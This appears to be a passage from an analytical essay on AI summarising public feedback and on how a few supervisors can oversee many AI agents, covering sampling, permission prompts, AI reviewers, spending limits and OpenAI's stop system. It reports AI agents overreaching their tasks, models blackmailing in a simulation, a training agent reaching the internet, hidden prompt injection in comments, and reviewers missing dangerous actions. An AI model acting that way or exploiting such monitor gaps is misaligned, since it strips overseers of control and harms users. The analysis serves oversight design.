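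The essay's example is the grain trade in nineteenth-century Chicago, where merchants sorted grain into broad grades so that buyers did not have to inspect it. Grain elevator owners could then buy grain of different quality from farmers and mix in just enough good grain for the whole batch to earn a higher grade. Farmers felt cheated, but found it hard to explain how a seemingly technical system was harming them. A passenger whose report ends up under "condition of buses" is in a similar position, because the company can truthfully reply that it processed every comment.

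People who rely on a model's summaries should therefore check for themselves what the summaries tend to lose. Statistical models trade accuracy on rare cases for accuracy on common ones, and their output may not show when a case is unfamiliar. The transport ministry hoped to use its models' internal probabilities to identify doubtful assignments, but the probabilities indicated near certainty for every assignment tested, including those that reviewers thought were wrong.

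The essay also draws on Daniel Berliner's argument that AI is good at finding broad patterns in public comments but poor at spotting what is both specific and new, which is often the reason for asking the public. A door that traps a passenger is rare among the 5,000 comments, but the danger is familiar, and a model can look for it if somebody asks. Berliner's objection is stronger for a fault that nobody has described before, so a company also needs someone to read the comments that fit no category. Consult's 47 uses of "Other" suggest that the company should not rely on the model to identify those comments.

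Despite these losses, models can connect information that an organisation has but has never put together. The bus company's model might match the passengers' reports with three mechanics' notes about the same type of door, a connection that no ranking of passenger comments would reveal.

### What people write once a model reads it

People adapt their feedback to whoever or whatever will read it. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes how local officials in China manipulated the statistics their superiors used to judge them, and predicts similar tactics if superiors start using reports written by language models. An official could tell staff to word internal documents so that the model's report is flattering. A respondent could go further and hide an instruction to the model in a comment. The transport ministry says it is testing its tool against such attacks.

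AI can also lose first-hand detail when it writes comments rather than condensing them. *DOCKET* (2026) asked models to comment on proposed United States regulations from the viewpoint of groups such as companies, unions and individuals. Procedural points made up 60 per cent of the models' claims, compared with 16 per cent of people's, and claims from first-hand experience fell to 0.8 per cent. An agency that consulted simulated citizens would therefore hear a lot about procedure and almost nothing like "the door closed on my arm". A real passenger who uses a chatbot to improve a complaint can still supply that detail, so AI-assisted comments can still have value.

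Generated comments also distort the counts. If a campaign sends the bus company 5,000 comments about fares, the door reports fall from 0.24 to 0.12 per cent of the total. The severity channel still flags the door reports. Someone could flood that channel too, with invented accidents, but when a report identifies a particular bus, an engineer can easily check it by testing the door.

AI interviewers, which are chatbots that ask follow-up questions, could make reports more specific. If a passenger types "the doors are bad", the chatbot might ask which bus it was and whether anyone got hurt. It can do this for thousands of people at once, before any feedback is condensed. But it also chooses which remarks to follow up, and if it favours familiar ones, it would lose unusual ones before the feedback is even summarised. The company could test this by randomly giving people a form, a chatbot or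 a human interviewer, and counting the separate, genuine faults each method uncovered.

The same questions may discourage staff from being honest. If only three drivers work nights at a depot, a report that gives the depot, the shift and the bus almost identifies its author. Drivers who suspect their manager can search the originals may leave out these details or write nothing, and the manager may take the silence to mean that nothing is wrong. An outside body could hold the original comments and pass on only the fault and the bus number. That protects the driver, but the manager cannot phone the person who saw the problem and has to trust whoever condensed the report.

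## Whether a few people can oversee many AI agents

An AI agent that pays refunds and orders stock has already acted by the time anyone reads about it, whereas a minister who doubts a summary can ask for another before deciding. Suppose an online shop runs 200 such agents, each taking 50 actions a day, under three supervisors who each work eight hours a day. If the supervisors looked at all 10,000 actions, they would have less than nine seconds for each.

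### The argument from requisite variety

Some people conclude from Ashby's law that human supervisors must fail as agents multiply. Under that law, a regulator cannot keep an outcome steady if it has too few responses for the disturbances it meets. In this argument, the supervisors are the regulator and the agents' behaviour is the source of disturbances. More agents, tools and tasks bring more kinds of situation, while a person's knowledge and attention stay about the same, so the supervisors eventually run out of suitable responses.

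Agents also interfere with one another. If any two of the shop's 200 agents can promise the last item in stock to different customers, 19,900 pairs could clash (200 × 199 / 2), and doubling the number of agents roughly quadruples the number of pairs. Telukunta and colleagues cite experiments in which populations of 24 to 200 language-model agents developed shared conventions and biases that no single agent had. They argue that unaided human oversight "fails structurally", and that the better a company becomes at launching agents automatically, the faster the agents' interactions outgrow its capacity to supervise them.

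The argument holds even if the agents are completely honest. Suppose the shop's agents are unsure about 1 per cent of their decisions and refer these to a supervisor, who takes five minutes to settle each one. With 200 agents, the supervisors get 100 questions a day, or a little over eight hours' work. With 2,000 agents, they get 83 hours' work a day, but three supervisors working eight-hour days have only 24 hours between them.

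Janssen uses the law to argue that a single audit is the wrong kind of regulator for agents that keep choosing new ways to carry out their tasks, because it acts only once. He calls this an application of the law, "not an information-theoretic proof". The wider argument calls for the same caution.

### Why the law proves less than it seems to

Ashby's law is about the number of possible states, so a misspelt greeting counts the same as a deleted customer database. If the shop's agents can make 1,000 kinds of mistake and 900 of them cost less than a pound, the owner can let those 900 happen. If people choose to hold only a few outcomes steady, such as the total paid in refunds and the privacy of customers' data, they need enough responses only for the disturbances that threaten those outcomes, which may be a small share of all disturbances.

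A single response can also deal with many disturbances. Stopping an agent produces much the same outcome whatever the agent was about to do. If that outcome is acceptable for 990 of the 1,000 kinds of mistake, the supervisors need other responses for only ten. A mistake made halfway through moving the shop's records to a new system may be one of the ten, because stopping the agent then could leave the records unusable.

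Ashby's law applies to the whole regulator, which can include machines. A spending limit works as well on 2,000 agents as on 200, and the person who sets it acts as Ashby's controller, who chooses the target. So the law shows that people who rely only on their own attention will be overwhelmed, but not that people must lose control.

Supervisors who can stop any agent still have to find out in time which one to stop. They also can only choose to protect outcomes they have thought of. For example, a shop that watches its refunds closely may not notice that its agents have begun promising delivery dates it cannot meet.

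### What a random sample can show

Supervisors can learn how often agents go wrong without seeing everything they do. Suppose they choose 299 decisions at random, examine each one carefully and find no errors. If 1 per cent or more of all the decisions were wrong, the chance of finding none in the sample would be at most

$$0.99^{299} \approx 0.0495$$

or just under 5 per cent. The supervisors can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below 1 per cent. The total number of decisions does not appear in the calculation, so 299 is enough for ten thousand decisions or ten billion. Ruling out lower error rates takes more work.

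| Error rate to rule out | Decisions to check, with no errors found | Time at three minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 15 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 150 hours |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 1,498 hours |

Sampling is the best reply to the claim that oversight must fail as agents multiply, because the number of decisions people must check does not grow with the number of agents. But it depends on reviewers recognising errors. If they catch only half, a clean sample of 299 rules out only error rates of 2 per cent or more, instead of 1 per cent or more. The result also applies only to the period sampled. Checking 60 decisions every day largely answers Janssen's objection to single audits, since five clean days give a sample of 300 and a general decline in quality would soon show.

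Supervisors can learn almost nothing about rare disasters from a sample that contains no errors. Suppose one of the day's 10,000 actions deletes the customer database. A sample of 299 has a 3 per cent chance of including that action, and the supervisors would have to check 9,500 actions to have a 95 per cent chance of finding it. One error in 10,000 is a rate of 0.01 per cent, so the supervisors could correctly conclude from a clean sample that the error rate was below 1 per cent on the day the shop lost its data. Even if the sample included the deletion, they would find it too late to prevent it.

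The shop should therefore sort actions by their possible consequences before it samples any. If only 20 actions a day can delete data or pay out a large sum, a supervisor can check them all in an hour, before they take effect.

This still leaves harm that arises from a combination of actions that each look harmless. In one of Janssen's examples, a company permits one agent to read confidential documents about a deal and another to send messages to a trading desk. A reviewer who saw either action alone would approve it. But information from the documents may have reached the desk, which would be a breach, and to find out, someone needs a record of where the messages' contents came from. Some reviews should therefore cover a whole piece of work instead of a single action.

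### How programmers supervise agents

Most of the data on how people supervise agents comes from software development. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running software, asks the user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file in its original default mode. Users accept 93 per cent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026) reports figures released by Anthropic in August 2026, which show that users approved 97 per cent of requests about single commands but rejected 39 per cent of Claude Code's plans for longer pieces of work.

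A high approval rate might only mean that most requests are harmless. Anthropic therefore tested whether people would notice a harmful one. It paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent and secretly replaced one of each tester's routine requests with a plainly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) blocked it, while an AI reviewer blocked 937 of the commands (89 per cent).

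*Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* attributes the result mainly to fading attention. Testers blocked about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and 5 per cent after more than 50 requests. But about five in six testers let the command through even at the start, so fading attention cannot be the main cause. Many may not have understood the command, or may have trusted the agent from the beginning (automation bias). They also had nothing of their own to lose in the isolated test environment, so they may have been less careful than a programmer looking after a company's real database.

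Experienced users tend to stop approving each step an agent takes. Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, published in February 2026, analysed millions of interactions with the company's agents. New users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with more than 40 per cent for users with around 750 sessions of experience. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. The longest uninterrupted runs grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months.

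The Decoder reports that Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which users stop approving each step and intervene when something goes wrong. This management by exception may well be a better use of their attention, but the interruption rate does not show whether they interrupted at the right moments. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start.

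People are less involved in the work that is hardest to check. On Anthropic's public service for software developers, some form of human oversight accompanied 87 per cent of agents' actions on simple tasks but 67 per cent on complex ones. Claude Code partly makes up for this by asking questions. On the most complex goals, according to the software company Cosmic, it stopped to ask for clarification in 16.4 per cent of turns, while people interrupted it in 7.1 per cent.

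Supervising an agent more closely does not necessarily mean understanding its work better. In the survey of developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), those who found monitoring and interruptions more demanding were also more likely to agree that they approved code they did not fully understand. The survey cannot show whether one caused the other. Of the responses about what would make developers grant agents more autonomy, 59 per cent mentioned limits on the agent, a clear view of its actions or a way to undo them. One developer wanted to decide what the agent could reach "without having to supervise every action".

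### Limiting what agents may do

The simplest way to save people's attention is to limit what the agents can do, as the developer prefers. The shop can stop its refund agents from paying more than £50 at a time and give them no access to the customer database. A person sets these limits, and they apply at any hour and to any number of agents.

The limits must cover totals as well as single actions. If all 10,000 actions in a day were refunds of £50, the shop would lose £500,000 without any agent breaking the rule. A further limit of £2,000 a day on all refunds together would cap this loss, and a person would have to approve any refunds beyond it.

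The main drawback of limits is that they stop agents from doing some work they could have done. A customer who is owed £80 has to wait for a supervisor, even if the case is obvious. Limits also need maintenance. Anthropic describes running Claude Code in a sandbox, a closed-off area of the computer, as safe but laborious, because someone must configure each new capability and anything that needs the internet breaks the isolation.

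Many users remove limits they find inconvenient. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had added rules that let some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. A limit may therefore not last if it is set by the person it inconveniences, which is a reason for a company to let someone else control the most important limits.

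The limits can change. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) propose "justified delegation", which means that a company should let an agent do more only where evidence shows that someone can detect its failures, recover from them safely and keep its authority within bounds. They reviewed research up to August 2026 and found better evidence for agents' growing abilities than for anyone's ability to check the results or recover from mistakes.

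Telukunta and colleagues want to make the adjustment automatic, using an error budget. If the shop tolerates 20 wrong refunds a month and its agents reach that number on the 18th, they would need approval for every refund for the rest of the month. This ties the agents' freedom to their record, but only errors that somebody has found count, so an agent whose mistakes go unnoticed would keep all its freedom.

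### Using AI to review AI

A second AI system can check each of an agent's actions before it takes effect. Anthropic announced that this would become the default on 14 August 2026 for new Claude Code sessions on individual paid plans and team accounts. Anthropic designed the reviewer to see the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so that it judges the actions themselves.

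The system doesn't check actions that can do little harm, such as reading a file. A fast filter screens all other actions and blocks uncertain cases, and a slower check then reviews whatever the filter has flagged. The company tested both stages on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted. In one such case, a user asked the agent to clean up old branches (separate versions of a program's code), and it tried to delete copies on a shared server.

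| | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overreaching actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |

The second stage makes the system bearable to use but causes more misses. With only 52 cases, the true share of misses could be between about 9 and 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to, which the user could have quickly confirmed or denied.

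Suppose the shop used a reviewer with the same error rates, and 10 of its 10,000 daily actions were dangerous. The reviewer would block about eight of them, let two through and wrongly block about 40 harmless ones. The wrong blocks would do little harm, because the agent usually finds another way to do the task, but the two missed actions might do serious damage. Anthropic says its reviewer should not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

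But the test with 1,053 testers showed that few people review that carefully. Results from actual use are consistent with this. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged for a second look, those with manual approval had a 6.3 per cent rate of severe unintended harm, compared with 2.4 per cent for those with the AI reviewer. The sessions were not randomly assigned, so some of the difference may come from the kind of work people did in each mode.

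AI review uses extra computing power. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI's new monitoring system adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers.

The reviewer may also make the same mistakes as the agent, a problem that is harder to see. If two reviewers each miss 17 per cent of dangerous actions and their mistakes are independent, about 3 per cent get past both. If they make exactly the same mistakes, 17 per cent still get through. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic had an AI agent run a small vending business, with a second agent as its chief executive. In Anthropic's offices, the business did much better than an earlier version without the chief executive, though the models had also improved. At the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system gave away a PlayStation and lost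 more than $1,000.

Reviewing may also get harder as models improve. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a report for the UK AI Security Institute, examines how AI systems may become harder to audit, monitor and investigate.

A company that relies on an AI reviewer therefore still needs people to check the reviewer. They can draw their random sample from the actions the reviewer allowed, which tests both the agents and the reviewer.

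### Having agents stop and ask

An agent can also refer a decision to a person. Claude Code does so when it needs clarification, and it must do so after its AI reviewer has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session. If no person is available, the program ends. An agent that is blocked repeatedly has probably misunderstood the task or is pursuing something the user doesn't want, so this is a sensible point for a person to take over.

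Questions about things a person can assess make better use of people's judgement than routine approvals do. The 39 per cent rejection rate for plans suggests that users read them. Some of those rejections were probably requests for a different approach, which would not show that users can spot a dangerous plan. Still, a user can more easily judge whether the whole job makes sense than whether a line of code will delete the wrong folder.

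Wiser Human, an AI safety organisation, tested ways to reduce blackmail by ten AI models in a simulation. The best-performing version gave the models a credible way to escalate a problem, along with reminders about compliance, and cut the blackmail rate from 38.7 per cent to 0.85 per cent.

Asking a person delays the work and takes up the time of whoever answers. The shop has to decide what happens when nobody answers. If an agent goes ahead after ten minutes of silence, a busy supervisor approves everything by default. If it waits indefinitely, customers wait too. The safer choice depends on whether the shop can undo the action, so it might let an agent send a replacement for a broken cup without an answer, but never close a customer's account without one.

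An agent may be confidently wrong, in which case it won't ask a supervisor for help. Suppose the shop's agents make 50 serious mistakes a day and recognise that they are unsure in 30 of those cases. They won't ask about the other 20, however promptly supervisors answer questions.

### How many supervisors the shop needs

These methods cover different risks, so the shop could combine them. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* found that only 0.8 per cent of agents' actions appeared irreversible. If the same were true of the shop's agents, supervisors could check every irreversible action in advance, answer the agents' questions and review a random sample. The table uses that figure and keeps the other assumptions above.

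| Supervisors' work per day | 200 agents | 2,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible actions (0.8%, three minutes each) | 4 hours | 40 hours |
| Agents' questions (1%, five minutes each) | 8.3 hours | 83.3 hours |
| Random sample (60 actions, three minutes each) | 3 hours | 3 hours |
| Total | 15.3 hours | 126.3 hours |
| For comparison, checking every action | 500 hours | 5,000 hours |

Three people could supervise 200 agents in this way and have time to spare. With 2,000 agents, the shop would need 16 people, far fewer than the 625 needed to check every action, but the number still grows almost in proportion to the number of agents. Only the sample stays the same size as agents are added, so the requisite-variety argument is right about the rest of the work.

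The shop can slow the growth in questions by turning answers into rules. If 40 of the day's 100 questions are about refunds for late parcels, a supervisor can write one rule that settles all such questions from then on. The rule is a variety amplifier in Beer's sense. It applies the supervisor's judgement to cases he or she never sees. Writing rules stops working when most questions are new. Agents added to do more of the same work are therefore easier to supervise than agents that keep getting new kinds of work.

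The totals also rest on the assumption that a supervisor who spends three minutes on an irreversible action will notice what is wrong with it. If supervisors caught as few dangerous actions as Anthropic's testers did, the four hours a day would be mostly wasted. The shop should plant some errors to see how many its supervisors catch.

### How OpenAI stops jobs and reviews models

Companies that develop AI models supervise agents on a much larger scale. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, sets out the company's safeguards from training to public release. The most detailed press report on it is 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), in Japanese. OpenAI gave the example of a research project in which 10,000 agents worked together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics. It also said that models in training take huge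 numbers of actions that no person looks at individually.

The company divides a model's life into three stages and requires a safety review of the model and its safeguards before the model moves from one stage to the next.

| Stage | Who uses the model | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in isolated systems | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal use | Staff, in their ordinary work | Training the model to behave as intended, automatic filters and monitoring |
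| Public release | Customers | The same training and filters, plus investigation afterwards |

OpenAI does not think training alone can yet prevent harm, so during research it isolates its most advanced models by training them without an internet connection. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the system alerts security staff and stops the job automatically. The risk increases greatly when the company starts using a model internally, because the model can then reach the company's messages and source code. By default, staff who use OpenAI's coding agent must have an automatic reviewer, which sends risky actions back to them for a decision.

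OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. It works on the computers that run the models, so it works even if a researcher hasn't written a stop function. The system also halts output if it fails, which will sometimes interrupt useful research unnecessarily but prevents models from running when nobody can stop them.

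The speed of the switch is only part of the problem, as an incident on 20 September 2026 shows. An agent in training gained limited internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to look into it three minutes later, but stopping the job took two and a half hours. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) says in its headline that the company's kill switch failed.

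If 10,000 agents each took one action every five seconds, they would take 70,000 actions in 35 seconds and 18 million in two and a half hours. A faster switch therefore helps a lot if the switch caused the delay, but a 35-second limit that starts after the decision changes little if people spent most of the time deciding what to do. An automatic stop when a model reaches the internet removes the time spent deciding, but only for incidents that somebody foresaw.

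After the September incident, people at OpenAI used their authority to pause the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while the company investigated. OpenAI then added two independent layers of protection against internet access. A supervisor watching single actions could not have ordered the pause, because it required someone who had been told what happened and could stop the company's most important work for eleven days.

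The required reviews are supposed to bring such decisions forward, before anything has gone wrong. OpenAI says it will stop training or withhold a release if the evidence of safety falls short. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any training run of this kind on a frontier model. The paper calls full safety cases, like those used in aviation or nuclear power, an "aspirational north star", so OpenAI does not yet claim to meet that standard.

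OpenAI also conducts these reviews itself. An internal safety group may check the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Outside organisations test the most capable models before release, but the company still decides whether to go ahead. A reviewer deciding whether to approve a model that hundreds of colleagues have worked on for months is under more pressure than a programmer approving a command, but has far more time to think. It would be easier to judge whether the reviews change anything if OpenAI published what the reviewers had found and how many reviews had delayed or stopped a model.
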